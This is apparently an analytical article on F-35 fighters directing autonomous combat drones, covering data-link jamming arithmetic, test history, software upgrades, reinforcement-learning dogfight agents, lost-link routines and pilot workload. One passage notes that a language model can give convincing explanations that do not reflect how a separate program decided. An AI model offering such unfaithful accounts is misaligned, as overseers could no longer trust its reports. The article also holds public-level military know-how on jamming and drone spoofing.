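Drones could use either solution. Installing MADL would give each one a direct, quiet connection to the F-35, and Kratos's XQ-58 Valkyrie has flown with MADL in tests. But the radio would add to the price of an aircraft that commanders want to be able to lose, and a wreck in enemy territory might contain some of the F-35's most closely guarded equipment. Alternatively, one drone could translate for the rest, so that only that drone would need the radio.

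The F-35 can transmit even less if the drones send most of the data. In the invented sortie, the scout has to report the movements of four aircraft every few seconds, while the F-35 pilot sends only a few orders. The scout's transmissions may reveal its own position but not that of the jet receiving them.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive an Update on the F-35 Aircraft Program* (2026) records a plan for F-35s to receive data from beyond the line of sight, starting in 2027. Lieutenant General Gregory Masiello, who runs the F-35 programme, spoke only of receiving, which would let a pilot use distant sources without transmitting back.

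Radio silence is of little use if radar can detect the jet anyway. Stealth coatings wear, and Marosko and Harrigian warn that a jet can become easier to detect during a single mission. DOT&E complains that none of the services has measured an F-35's radar cross-section in flight since initial operational testing ended in 2023. Without such measurements, it is hard to know how stealthy older jets still are.

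### Why a nearby commander helps

Jamming drowns out a signal at the receiver. When a drone is waiting for an order, what matters is how strong the jammer's signal is at the drone compared with the commander's. Both weaken with the square of the distance they travel, so:

jamming ÷ signal = (jammer's power ÷ commander's power) × (link distance ÷ jammer distance)²

Suppose an enemy jammer 100 kilometres from the drone transmits at the same power as the commander. If the commander is an F-35 pilot 20 kilometres from the drone, the ratio of jamming to signal is (20/100)², or 0.04, so the order arrives 25 times as strong as the jamming. If the commander is at a station 400 kilometres away, the ratio is (400/100)², or 16, so the jamming is 16 times as strong as the order.

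The F-35 pilot can instead use this advantage to stay hidden. At 20 kilometres, her radio needs only one four-hundredth of the distant station's power to deliver an equally strong signal. The distance at which an enemy can detect a transmitter grows with the square root of its power, so a receiver that could detect the station from 300 kilometres would detect the F-35 from only 15. She cannot have both benefits in full, because turning the power down that far raises the ratio of jamming to signal back to 16, the same as for the station.

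Orders are more exposed to jamming than reports. A jammer on the far side of the drone would be 120 kilometres from the F-35 and 500 from the station. Under the same assumptions, the ratio for the drone's reports is about 0.03 at the F-35 and 0.64 at the station. The station might therefore still receive the drone's reports after the drone stops receiving orders, though a small drone may have a weaker transmitter than the formula assumes.

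Much of what the formula leaves out helps the distant station. A ground station can have a far more powerful transmitter than a fighter, though the enemy's jammer may be powerful too. The drone's antenna can favour signals from the station's direction. If this makes the jamming it receives a hundred times weaker, the station's ratio drops from 16 to 0.16. Spreading the signal over many frequencies also helps, because a jammer that doesn't know the pattern has to divide its power among all of them. These measures also work for the F-35's link, so being close is still an advantage. But the figure of 16 does not mean that an enemy would cut off a well-designed distant link.

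The Earth's curvature is a firmer limit. A ground antenna ten metres high has line of sight to a drone at 10,000 metres from a little over 400 kilometres away, but from only about 140 kilometres if the drone descends to 1,000 metres. A satellite link avoids this limit, but the drone then depends on the satellite and on a much longer signal path. Kendall said in 2024 that armed drones needed "tight control" and that secure line-of-sight communication should be part of it, TWZ reported.

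Relays complicate the argument for a nearby fighter. If a second drone 20 kilometres from the first passes on the station's orders, the last link has the same ratio of 0.04 as the F-35's, even though the person giving the orders is hundreds of kilometres away. The formula is therefore a reason to have a radio nearby, but not necessarily a person. However, each relay transmits, adds delay and can be shot down, and an enemy can still jam the link between the station and the relay.

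Short messages are harder to detect, wherever the commander is. An order that names two targets, an area and a time limit might take 1,000 bits, roughly the size of a long text message. A link that carries 100,000 bits per second sends it in a hundredth of a second. To detect it, an enemy receiver has to be covering the right frequency and direction at that moment, and it has little time to take a bearing. Flying a drone by remote control requires a continuous flow of video and steering commands. Software that flies the drone by itself therefore makes the link harder to detect as well as reducing the pilot's work.

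An enemy can detect even brief signals. A drone that reports every five seconds for half an hour transmits 360 times, and detecting a small fraction of those transmissions could be enough to plot its course.

### Passing targets to other forces

F-35s have a longer record of supplying information than of directing drones. In a September 2016 test announced by Lockheed Martin, a Marine Corps F-35B at White Sands, New Mexico, detected a target beyond the horizon of a mock warship on land. The jet sent its data over MADL to a ground station connected to the ship's combat system, which shot the target down with an SM-6 missile. The test needed the ground station because an ordinary ship could not receive MADL.

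At Red Flag in 2017, F-35 pilots did a similar job for older aircraft. Perkins and Presa quote the squadron commander, Watkins, as saying that finding and attacking a single threat had previously taken many fourth-generation aircraft. F-35 pilots could now locate three or four threats at a time, attack them and then bring in the older jets behind them.

*Statement of Lieutenant General Gregory Masiello* (Masiello, 2026), his written testimony, makes the same case from combat, citing the F-35's "role as quarterback in the fight" in the American operations Midnight Hammer and Epic Fury against Iran. Masiello told the senators that many operators had described the jet to him in such terms. The public testimony gives no example of what an F-35 pilot saw, whom she told and what they did with the information, so it supports the claim only as far as one trusts the operators and Masiello.

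Perkins and Presa warned that some countries with older jets might be reluctant to depend on another nation's F-35s to find and assign their targets. NATO countries buying the F-35 also disagreed about whether its pilot should become a partial command node, which a radio gateway will not settle. An air force that refuses to let a foreign pilot choose its targets may still want the F-35's tracks.

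### Tests with drones

The F-35's first flights with a modern jet drone had modest results. In December 2020, the U.S. Air Force flew an XQ-58 Valkyrie with an F-22 and an F-35 over Arizona. The drone carried a radio gateway intended to let the two fighters exchange data, but the Air Force said it lost its connection soon after take-off. In 2024, Kratos announced that a Valkyrie had located targets on its own and sent their coordinates to Marine Corps F-35s. The jets received information from the drone in that test, but a command aircraft must also direct drones.

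In November 2024, Lockheed Martin announced a test with the University of Iowa in which a person in the back seat of an L-39 training jet used a touchscreen to order two L-29 jets to attack simulated enemy fighters. Software flew the L-29s, which stood in for drones, and no F-35 took part.

A few weeks later the company said it had controlled a drone in flight with "the same hardware and software architectures built for future F-35 flight testing". It also said its tablet could direct several drones from the cockpit of an F-35 or F-22. TWZ reported this as a demonstrated ability of the F-35, but the company's wording could equally describe a test of equipment intended for the jet or an F-35 pilot directing a drone in the air. In the same announcement, the company promised more work in 2025 on integrating drones with the two fighters "in real-world flight tests".

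In a US Navy simulator, F-35 pilots have used touchscreen tablets to direct several drones while fighting complex threats, according to NAVAIR's *F-35 pilots and Navy Collaborative Combat Aircraft hone tactics in Joint Simulation*. They sat in replica cockpits inside domes at Patuxent River in Maryland. The F-35 programme also used the simulator for part of its operational testing, and it lets crews practise against threats that no test range can reproduce. It is well suited to trying out tactics, but a simulated radio link fails only in the ways its designers have thought of. NAVAIR published no results, such as how many drones a pilot managed or how many enemies got through.

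General Atomics' test used real aircraft instead of a simulation, with an Avenger drone in the air. But the F-35 was parked, so its pilot did not have to fly, and the jet did not have to keep an antenna pointed at the drone while manoeuvring.

In the summer of 2026, F-35s flew beside the first two types of CCA. Anduril released a photograph of its FQ-44A Fury with an F-35A and said the flight was part of a July exercise. General Atomics followed with a picture of its FQ-42A Vengeance in formation with an F-35A and an F-15E, but did not say when it was taken. Reporting on the FQ-42A's flight in September, D'Urso distinguishes flying alongside an F-35 from taking orders from one. Both drones were using their own mission autonomy, and the fighters did not control them. Newdick (2026), in *Anduril's YFQ-44A Fury CCA Has Flown Alongside F-35s*, and Trevithick (2026), in *General Atomics FQ-42A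 Vengeance CCA Now Flying Together With USAF Fighters*, also reported that month that real teaming was still to come.

The formation flights were still useful, because fighter pilots need to trust that a pilotless jet will hold its position and keep clear of them, and the Air Force's experimental unit at Creech in Nevada has to learn to schedule, launch and recover the two kinds of aircraft together. But the first pilot to direct a CCA in flight, in October, was in an F-22, the programme's threshold platform. According to D'Urso, the Air Force is only considering integration with the F-35A, along with the F-16 and two versions of the F-15.

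### Technology Refresh 3 and Block 4

The F-35's Technology Refresh 3 (TR-3) upgrade replaces its main computers, memory and cockpit displays. Block 4 adds a long list of capabilities, including weapons, electronic warfare and communications, many of which need TR-3's computing power. Laird calls Block 4's enhancements "essential for managing multiple CCAs simultaneously" and says TR-3 gives the jet the processing capacity to act as a command node.

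Block 4 and TR-3 are both late. The original plan was to deliver 66 Block 4 capabilities by 2026. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025) reported that the programme had shortened the list and expected to finish it in 2031 at the earliest. The estimated cost had risen from $10.6 billion to $16.5 billion by 2021, and the Pentagon had not updated the estimate since. TR-3 was about three years behind schedule. Test pilots found that its software did not start up reliably and that the radar and cockpit displays were unstable. A new version of the infrared cameras around the airframe was also unfinished.

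To keep new jets from piling up at the factory, the programme began accepting them in July 2024 with reduced software that disabled some combat functions available on older F-35s. Lockheed told Breaking Defense in June 2025 that it believed the software was ready and that the government still had to validate one combat capability. DOT&E, however, reported that none of the 158 TR-3 jets the American services had received by the end of September 2025 was combat-capable. The first two versions of the TR-3 software were unsuitable even for operational testing, which is now due to begin with the third.

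Most F-35s still have the older TR-2 computers, and their software has had problems too. The programme planned three versions of the latest release and needed at least thirteen. During the year, testers reported 17 new deficiencies, six of them in the most serious category. Many affected functions that had worked in earlier versions. Bloomberg Government's *F-35 Software Upgrades ‘Stagnated’ as Jets Fly Iran Missions* (2026) applied DOT&E's phrase "predominantly unusable" to TR-3, but DOT&E was describing the TR-2 release and its use in further operational testing. The jets over Iran used software that the services had already fielded.

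The latest official account is more positive. In June 2026 Masiello told the Senate Armed Services Committee that TR-3 was "not a degrader", meaning it was not what kept jets from being fully ready. He said squadrons had 22 of the Block 4 capabilities, out of a total his written statement gives as 55. Seven had arrived in the previous year's upgrade, and six more were due that summer. DOT&E, by contrast, says the programme fielded no new combat capability in fiscal 2025. Both can be right if the seven arrived after that year ended in September, or if the two offices count differently.

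Older jets are beginning to receive the new computers. Carmona (2026), writing for the programme office, reports that a depot in North Carolina started converting the first three operational F-35Bs in February and returned two of them in May. At that pace, the F-35 fleet will contain both configurations for years. The Marine Corps has accepted six of the newest jets without radar because it is waiting for a new model, the APG-85. Masiello also said that the complete Block 4 package would use all of the aircraft's cooling capacity, about 32 kilowatts.

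GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) found that the share of time an F-35 could perform all of its missions fell from 38 per cent in fiscal 2021 to 25 per cent in fiscal 2025. The rest of the time, a jet might still have the working radar and data link that a command aircraft would want, but the figure doesn't show how often it does.

### Does directing drones depend on the upgrades?

Basic control of a drone probably does not depend on TR-3. A tablet has its own processor, screen and software, so the aircraft only needs a radio connection to the drone. In 2015, according to TWZ, a Marine Corps Harrier, a much older jet without the F-35's sensor fusion, commanded a Kratos drone over a data link. In his written statement, Masiello says that TR-3 makes possible improvements in electronic warfare, weapons and mission systems, but he does not mention drones.

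Laird's claim is more plausible if the F-35 has to treat drones as its own sensors and command them through its own touchscreen or over MADL. Its fusion software would have to accept the drones' tracks, avoid counting them twice and show them with the rest. Giving orders this way would also require software changes inside the aircraft. More drones would mean more tracks to process. Neither Laird nor the official reviews give a figure for the computing needed, so it is unclear whether TR-2 could handle two drones but not six, or could handle both.

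Testing may be a bigger obstacle than computing power. DOT&E wants eight fully equipped F-35s in the air for realistic trials, which takes about twelve aircraft to guarantee, and expects the programme to fall short. Masiello acknowledges that for years the software grew more complex faster than the programme could integrate and test it. Any drone-control function built into the jet would have to wait behind weapons and electronic warfare that the services ordered long ago. A separate tablet avoids most of that delay. John Clark, then head of Lockheed's Skunk Works, said in 2024 that tablets might be the fastest way to begin experimenting, though perhaps not the final answer.

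## What can the drone do on its own?

A loyal wingman's software can now take off, hold formation with another drone and fly a practised long-range tactic after a short order from a person. Software beat experienced fighter pilots in simulated dogfights as early as 2020, though the rules of the contest helped it a great deal. There is much less public evidence that software can do the harder jobs of deciding whether an unclear contact is an enemy and coping with an opponent who is trying to mislead the drone.

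### Flying, tactics and limits

The company that builds the aircraft also supplies its flight autonomy, because the software has to suit that aircraft's wings, engine and control surfaces. Anduril relied on autonomy more than most. Tyler Gavin, an engineer there, says in Aerospace America's *Air Force pushes Collaborative Combat Aircraft from concept to combat readiness* that the company deliberately did not build a ground station with a stick and throttle for its Fury. Losey (2025) reports in *Anduril’s drone wingman begins flight tests* that the aircraft's first flight test, in October 2025, was already semi-autonomous.

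Mission autonomy software gives the flight software its instructions. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, who commands the Air Force's experimental CCA unit, calls it "essentially the pilot in the seat" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA’s AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight*. When a person orders a take-off, the mission software passes the order on and the flight software carries it out. Shield AI (2026) says that an autopilot follows a planned route, while its mission software, Hivemind, can also fly around obstacles, coordinate with other aircraft and respond to surprises.

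Limits stop either layer from doing something unsafe. A separate program checks every manoeuvre the mission software requests and overrides any that would break the airframe, take the drone out of the permitted area or cause a collision. Many crewed F-16 fighters have carried a similar system since 2014, which takes control from the pilot at the last moment if the jet is about to hit the ground.

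The check can be simple arithmetic. A drone that pulls out of a dive at speed *v* with *n* times the force of gravity follows a curve with a radius of about *v*² / ((*n* − 1)*g*), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. At 250 metres per second and five times gravity, the radius is about 1,600 metres. The drone then loses about 210 metres of height pulling out of a 30-degree dive, and another 60 during a half-second delay, so the limiter has to act about 275 metres above the lowest permitted height. For a 60-degree dive, the figure is about 900 metres.

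A small program like this is much easier to test than a neural network, and it works the same way whatever commands the network sends. But engineers have to choose its margins. If the margins are too wide, the limiter interrupts useful manoeuvres, and if they are too narrow, the drone may crash.

Some rules about weapons can work the same way. Anderson points out that NATO's rules of engagement already include measurable items, such as safe zones, lists of sensitive targets and minimum distances. Software can check whether a target is inside a forbidden area as easily as it checks height, but determining whether an aircraft is hostile is harder because the evidence may be wrong.

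### One order, step by step

Suppose the pilot in the invented sortie tells her two drones to "intercept that group", meaning the four approaching aircraft. The figures below are again illustrative round numbers.

The mission software first has to make the order precise. "That group" becomes four track numbers, and the pilot's standing limits apply, such as the area the drones may enter and a rule that they may not fire without her approval. The software then checks whether the drones can carry out the order. The shooter has two missiles for four aircraft, so the software should report that the shooter can attack only two of them.

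The group is 90 kilometres from the drones. If the drones fly at 250 metres per second and the group approaches at 300, the distance shrinks by 550 metres every second. The shooter will reach a suitable firing distance, 40 kilometres in this example, after about 90 seconds.

By spreading out instead of flying straight at the group, the drones can locate it with their radars off. Suppose each drone's infrared sensor measures direction to within a tenth of a degree and the group is 70 kilometres away. If the drones are 5 kilometres apart, the distance they get by crossing their bearings is typically wrong by about 2.4 kilometres. At 20 kilometres apart, the error falls to about 600 metres. The software might therefore send the drones to opposite sides and have the scout switch on its radar briefly to improve the estimate. It sends headings, heights and speeds to the flight software and changes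 them whenever the group turns.

At 40 kilometres the shooter asks the pilot for permission to fire. A useful request would list the tracks the shooter proposes to attack, the evidence that they are hostile and the time left to decide. If the shooter keeps going, it will be 25 kilometres from the group 27 seconds later, and in much more danger. The software therefore needs a default action, such as turning away, in case the pilot is too busy to answer.

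Programmers can write some of these steps, such as counting missiles or working out a closing speed, as fixed rules. A trained neural network is most useful for choosing manoeuvres against an opponent who reacts.

The Navy trial with BQM-177A drones tested part of this sequence. Shield AI (2026) reports that Hivemind first flew the type in August 2025, to check the flight controls and basic behaviours, and flew two of the drones together over the Point Mugu range in California that December. According to a Navy official quoted by NAVAIR, it was the first time the service had flown a fully autonomous aircraft on a mission out of sight of its remote-control operator. The intruders were simulated, so the drones did not have to find them with their own sensors or work out whose they were.

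### Another company's software

The U.S. Air Force buys drones with "mission autonomy sold separately", as Colonel John Dayton told Military Embedded Systems. This works only if every company's software can exchange the same messages with every aircraft. The Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA) defines those messages. The government owns the standard, so no contractor can block rivals from using it or charge them for it.

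The U.S. Air Force's *Air Dominance Architectures* (2025) describes a division of work in which the aircraft maker supplies flight autonomy and a connection that meets the standard, and a second company supplies mission software that plugs into that connection. A consortium has also written a developer's kit for the software companies, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Air Force Validates Software Architecture for Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program*.

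The Air Force wanted to keep the two software layers apart for two reasons. A company that owns both an aircraft and its software can set the price and pace of every change, which the service calls "vendor lock". Changing one part of tightly connected software can also require retesting the whole aircraft. With the layers separate, the Air Force hopes to update tactics often without having to prove each time that the aircraft is safe to fly.

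Companies have since tested several software swaps in flight. In February 2026 Collins Aerospace's Sidekick software flew General Atomics' YFQ-42A for more than four hours while a person on the ground gave it commands. On 24 February Anduril's YFQ-44A took off and flew itself to a set point, where Hivemind took over and completed a series of test tasks. Anduril's Lattice software then repeated the tasks before the aircraft landed, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight*. On Northrop Grumman's Talon IQ test aircraft, Hivemind flew a patrol and target-engagement manoeuvres, then handed control back to Northrop's software.

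The U.S. Air Force's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)* says that companies can move software between aircraft "in hours rather than months". Ben Bradley of Shield AI said that fitting Hivemind to a new type of aircraft takes weeks. These may be different tasks, since reloading software that already works on an aircraft should be much quicker than fitting it for the first time. Even weeks would be fast compared with the F-35, whose pilots have waited years for some updates.

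The U.S. Air Force set up a pool of six software suppliers in June 2026. It paid three of them, Anduril, Collins and Shield AI, to compete in the first of two six-month rounds, and plans to choose a main supplier by summer 2027. A supplier will receive its full licence fee only if the software meets its users' needs, according to *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*.

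Programs that share a standard connection can still perform differently. The Air Force promises in *Air Force accelerates warfighter tech, releases foundational open architectures* that companies can update mission software without affecting whether an aircraft is safe to fly. But a new version could fly safely and still put the drone in a bad position to fight, so pilots would have to relearn how it behaves. The arrangement also creates a conflict of interest because aircraft makers are responsible for fitting the mission software, and two of them, Anduril and General Atomics, are also in the pool of software suppliers. Each may have to help a competitor's product work well on its own jet.

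### Learning by trial and error

Reinforcement learning trains software by letting it act, scoring the results and making high-scoring actions more likely. The best public account of how this works for a fighter is *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021), by a Lockheed Martin team that entered the trials, a 2020 contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. It describes the simulator, the scoring and the mistakes.

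The software flew a simulated F-16 by moving its controls 50 times a second, so a five-minute fight involved 15,000 choices. It damaged its opponent by pointing the F-16's nose at it, within a cone 2 degrees wide, from 500 to 3,000 feet away (about 150 to 900 metres). The damage per second fell linearly from 1 at 500 feet to zero at 3,000 feet. An aircraft lost if its health reached zero or if it flew below 1,000 feet.

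A beginner moving the controls at random would almost never point at another jet for long enough to score, and so would have nothing to learn from. The engineers solved this with "reward shaping", which adds points for useful steps such as getting behind the opponent. They also rewarded variety. In simplified form, the software learned to maximise the sum over the whole fight of

*r* + *αH*

where *r* is the reward at each moment, *H* measures how varied its choices are in that situation and *α* sets how much variety is worth. Without the second term, the software might settle on the first trick that worked and never find a better one.

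Lockheed's team trained three specialist networks. One was for getting behind the opponent and staying there, another for taking careful shots, and the third for taking aggressive ones. A fourth network learned to choose which specialist should fly at each moment.

The scoring rules affected how well the software fought. One late version, scored only on the damage it dealt and took, won 91 more fights than it lost against three test opponents. Two later versions used the same specialists but also earned points for aiming at the opponent and had a scoring term for the altitude floor. They won 119 and 126 more fights than they lost. The team also changed the starting positions, so the scoring may not explain the whole difference.

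The last version also lost 58 of its test fights, three of them by flying below the altitude floor. In a real aircraft, those three losses might have been crashes, which is a good reason to have a separate limiter.

### AlphaDogfight

Eight teams reached the finals in August 2020. They fought agents from DARPA and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory on the first day and one another on the second, and the best four entered a knockout round on the third. Heron Systems, a small American company, beat Lockheed in the final. Heron's software then beat an experienced Air Force F-16 pilot 5–0. Pope and colleagues report that Lockheed's agent also beat a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course 5–0.

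The simulator modelled the F-16's flight accurately, but it gave the software its opponent's exact position, speed, orientation and remaining health, which no fighter pilot has. Exact information matters a great deal because the target zone is so narrow. At 2,000 feet, the edge of the cone is only 35 feet from its centre. An aircraft crossing at 500 feet per second moves 50 feet in a tenth of a second, so aiming from a reading that old would leave the aircraft outside the cone unless the software had predicted its movement correctly.

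The software also took many head-on shots, which Air Force pilots avoid in training because of the danger of collision. A human pilot who had spent years following that rule may have been unprepared for these shots. Because the fight took place in a simulator, a collision could not have killed anyone.

In the trials, software trained by reinforcement learning flew precisely and aggressively enough to beat good pilots in a guns-only fight with perfect information. That result is now six years old, and later tests have replaced much of the simulation with real aircraft. Guns-only fights have also become rare. DARPA chose this kind of fight partly because pilots learn its manoeuvres before moving on to harder missions, and because it wanted pilots to trust the software.

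### Skyborg, the X-62A and the F-16s

Skyborg was the Air Force Research Laboratory's attempt to build one autonomy system for many drones. The project was under way by 2018. On 29 April 2021 its software flew a Kratos Mako drone over the Gulf of Mexico for a little over two hours, following navigation commands and staying within set boundaries. Two months later the same core software flew a General Atomics Avenger, and that October it flew two Avengers together.

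These flights showed that one program could fly aircraft from two manufacturers, which is the idea behind A-GRA, and obey limits while doing so. They had little to do with fighting.

In December 2022, software trained for combat flew a real aircraft, the X-62A, at Edwards Air Force Base in California. The X-62A is a modified two-seat F-16 whose computers can make it handle like other aircraft, and it carries pilots who can take over. Against simulated opponents, DARPA's software flew close-combat manoeuvres and software from the Air Force Research Laboratory fought beyond visual range. The programs flew the jet for more than 17 hours in total. DARPA reported no major problems but some differences between the flights and the simulations.

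By September 2023 the X-62A had progressed to mock dogfights against a crewed F-16, starting with defensive manoeuvres and moving on to attacks. The two jets came within about 2,000 feet of each other. Over 21 flights, engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of the software. The safety pilots did not have to take over during the dogfights, but DARPA did not say who won. The tests are therefore good evidence that the software could fly close to another aircraft without breaking safety rules, but they do not show that it fought better than the F-16's pilot.

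In May 2024 Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, sat in the front seat while the software flew several engagements against a crewed fighter. Anderson quotes his conclusion that air forces without this technology would "fall victim" to those with it. Kendall already supported the drones, and a safe flight did not test his prediction.

In July 2023 the research laboratory's AI programs also flew a drone, an XQ-58A Valkyrie, from Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. According to the U.S. Air Force's *AI agents pilot XQ-58A Valkyrie*, the programs had already gone through millions of hours of simulated combat and ten flights on the X-62A. Engineers had then connected them to the Valkyrie's real equipment on the ground while a computer simulated the flight. Each step replaced part of the simulation with something real, so that engineers could find a fault before it caused the loss of an aircraft.

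The Air Force wanted to do this work with more aircraft than its single X-62A. In April 2024, the first three of six F-16s arrived at Eglin for a project called VENOM, which fits them with autonomy software and keeps a pilot on board to switch it on and off. DARPA's next programme, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements, moved from one-on-one dogfights to groups of aircraft fighting beyond visual range.

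European companies were working on the same problem. In May and June 2025, Saab flew a Gripen E fighter with Centaur, mission software from the German company Helsing. On the third flight, Centaur manoeuvred against a real Gripen D beyond visual range and signalled to the pilot when to fire. The signal was similar to the request to fire in the intercept example, except that the person receiving it was in the same aircraft.

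### Why a good simulator pilot may fly badly

Learning by trial and error takes millions of fights, and many of the early ones end in a crash, so engineers have to do most of the training in simulators. The software learns whatever wins there, including tricks that work only because the simulator is slightly wrong. If the simulated jet gains speed too easily after a hard turn, the software may learn to turn too hard.

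Heather Penney, a former F-16 pilot now at the Mitchell Institute, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that differences such as humidity and wind make the move from simulation to real flight "very difficult". The drone also has to rely on its own sensors, whose readings arrive late, contain errors and sometimes stop.

Engineers can vary the weather, the aircraft's weight, sensor delays and sensor errors from one simulated fight to the next, a method called domain randomisation. The software then has to learn behaviour that works across all the variations, in the hope that the real aircraft will resemble one of them. Pope and colleagues planned to add these variations, along with incomplete information about the opponent. The method helps with problems that engineers can describe in advance, but does little about those they don't foresee.

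Aerospace America reports that McMullen, speaking about developmental testing, found it harder to connect AI agents to existing hardware and data links than to create the agents.

### Two CCAs over Nevada

When mission software first flew CCAs in February 2026, Jensen's unit treated it like a student pilot, checking whether it could stay in its allotted airspace and avoid other aircraft. Colonel Helfrich said both Hivemind and Sidekick had performed as expected.

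The first public test of CCAs fighting together came eight months later. On 26 October, Hivemind flew two FQ-44As in coordinated air combat manoeuvres at the Nevada Test and Training Range, according to *FQ-44A Fury* (Καραϊωσηφίδης, 2026). *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reported that Hivemind flew them in formation and used tactics for fighting other aircraft beyond visual range, both firsts for CCAs. The date comes from Shield AI, according to *Shield AI Hivemind Flies Multiple Air Force CCAs in Formation* (Comoglio, 2026).

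Shield AI, which flew the two CCAs, bought Heron Systems, the winner of the AlphaDogfight Trials, in 2021. Heron's software fought one opponent at close range in a simulator, while the two real jets in Nevada had to keep track of each other and divide a task, as a pilot would need drones sent ahead to do.

*US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) describes a test earlier in October in which an F-22 pilot gave an FQ-44A "high-level directives" in flight. That test covered orders from a person to a drone, and the other covered cooperation between drones. An intercept like the invented one needs both together, against an enemy who may do something unexpected. Flying a set tactic correctly is weaker evidence that a drone could do this, just as a pilot can fly a practised manoeuvre well but choose the wrong moment for it.

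### When the link goes quiet

A loyal wingman has to detect that its link has failed before it can respond, which is difficult when its leader is trying to stay hidden. The simplest method is for the leader's radio to send a short signal every few seconds, so that a gap indicates a problem. But an F-35 pilot who is avoiding detection may send nothing for several minutes, so the drone needs a limit on how long a silence counts as normal. If the limit is too short, the drone will abandon its task whenever the pilot is being careful, and if it is too long, the drone will keep following an order that she may no longer want.

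Engineers usually separate carrying out a task from dealing with failures. Nagarajan, Dauer and Holzapfel (2026) call these mission management and contingency management. A remotely piloted aircraft that loses its link is typically programmed to climb, which may restore the line of sight, then fly to a chosen point, circle there for a set time and go home by a planned route.

The routines a drone follows when it loses its control link can fail. In August 2010 a US Navy Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, lost its link during a test in Maryland. A software fault stopped it from returning to base, and it flew 23 miles towards Washington and into restricted airspace before its operators regained control from another ground station.

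An enemy might also exploit the routine, because a drone that always heads home when jammed is predictable. After an American RQ-170 stealth drone came down in Iran in December 2011, an Iranian engineer claimed that his side had jammed its link, waited for it to start flying home and then fed it false satellite-navigation signals so that it landed in Iran. American officials blamed a malfunction.

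Shield AI (2026) says that Hivemind understands a commander's intent and keeps working when "the datalink goes dark". In practice, the software has to store that intent in a concrete form, such as a task, an area, a time limit and what to do if each goes wrong. Patrolling and scouting are easy to continue because the drones can still coordinate if the link between them works, and they can store what they see and report it later.

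Continuing an attack is much harder, even on a target the pilot has already chosen. If the drone was relying on the F-35's track, that track goes out of date. A jet flying at 300 metres per second could be anywhere within 9 kilometres of its last position after 30 seconds, and within 36 kilometres after two minutes. The drone has to find the target again with its own sensors and confirm it is the same aircraft. A short time limit on the order is therefore a practical safeguard as well as a legal one.

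A drone that flies home also has to avoid being shot down by its own side. It may be unable to answer an identification signal, and friendly fire destroyed even crewed American fighters in 2026. Following a corridor at an agreed height and time would help, but an enemy who learned the corridor could use it too.

### Unclear targets and deliberate tricks

None of the public tests required a drone to decide whether an unknown aircraft was hostile. The simulated fights had one opponent, already identified to the software, and in the mock dogfights everyone knew which F-16 was playing the enemy.

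Better recognition software will help, but friendly aircraft may outnumber hostile ones so heavily, as they did in the Gulf War, that even a small error rate produces more false warnings than true ones. Combining several independent signs of an aircraft's identity would reduce the errors, and so would a pilot who knows where friendly aircraft should be. The pilot can catch a mistake only if she has information the software lacks or if the software shows her how uncertain its answer is.

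Deception is different because the opponent looks for situations that the software handles badly. An enemy who notices that the drones always chase intruders could repeatedly send two jets towards them and turn the jets back at 45 kilometres until the drones run short of fuel. A human wingman would probably become suspicious after the second approach. Software might also recognise the pattern if its designers had trained it against that trick.

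Software that wins almost every practice fight may still have weaknesses that an enemy could find. KataGo, a program that learned the game of Go by playing against itself, is far stronger than any human player. In 2022 researchers trained a second program to look for KataGo's weaknesses, and it beat KataGo in more than 97 per cent of their games, although amateurs could easily beat the second program. An air battle is harder for software than Go, because it has no fixed rules and neither side can see everything.

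Jensen wants to question the software after each flight, as pilots question one another, with a language model explaining what the software did and why. This would save a lot of time. But a language model can give a convincing reason that has little to do with how a separate program made its choice, so engineers would have to check the explanations by changing the situation and seeing whether the software's behaviour changed as predicted.

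A better test of deception would be to fly the drones against skilled pilots who may try anything, and publish how often the pilots fool them. Jensen said he wanted to take CCAs to major exercises "as soon as we can", and named Red Flag, where the opposing pilots' job is to find weaknesses.

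## How many drones can one pilot direct, and must the director be in a fighter?

Simulator studies suggest that a fighter pilot can direct about three drones by giving short orders, but no public test has measured the limit in real combat. The limit depends mostly on the pilot's attention, because she also has to fly her own jet, watch for threats and decide whom to attack, and every extra drone gives her more reports to read and requests to answer. A second crew member, controllers in a radar aircraft or a command centre on the ground could take over part of this work. The more they take over, the weaker the argument that the F-35 is the natural command aircraft.

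### The fan-out estimate

Robotics researchers use a measure called fan-out to estimate how many machines one person can supervise. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), based it on two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working well enough after its operator stops paying attention to it. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to attend to it each time, including working out what it is doing.

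fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Suppose a drone can work alone for 60 seconds and each interaction with the pilot takes 15 seconds. While the first drone works alone, the pilot has time for four others, so one pilot can direct 60/15 + 1, or five drones. In combat the situation changes faster, so orders go out of date sooner. If that cuts the time a drone can work alone from 60 seconds to 15, the pilot can direct only two.

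Both answers assume that the pilot does nothing else. In the calm case each drone takes 15 of every 75 seconds, a fifth of her time, so five drones take all of it. If flying and fighting use 60 per cent of her time, she can supervise two drones when things are calm. In combat each drone needs half her time, so the remaining 40 per cent is not enough to supervise even one properly.

### What the formula leaves out

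The formula assumes that the drones need attention one after another, but in a fight they are likely to need it together. If four drones each need a 15-second decision at the same moment, the last one waits 45 seconds. In the hypothetical intercept, the gap to the enemy shrank by 550 metres a second. If the last drone was 40 kilometres from the enemy when it requested permission to fire, it would be about 15 kilometres away by the time the pilot got to it, unless its software had already turned it round.

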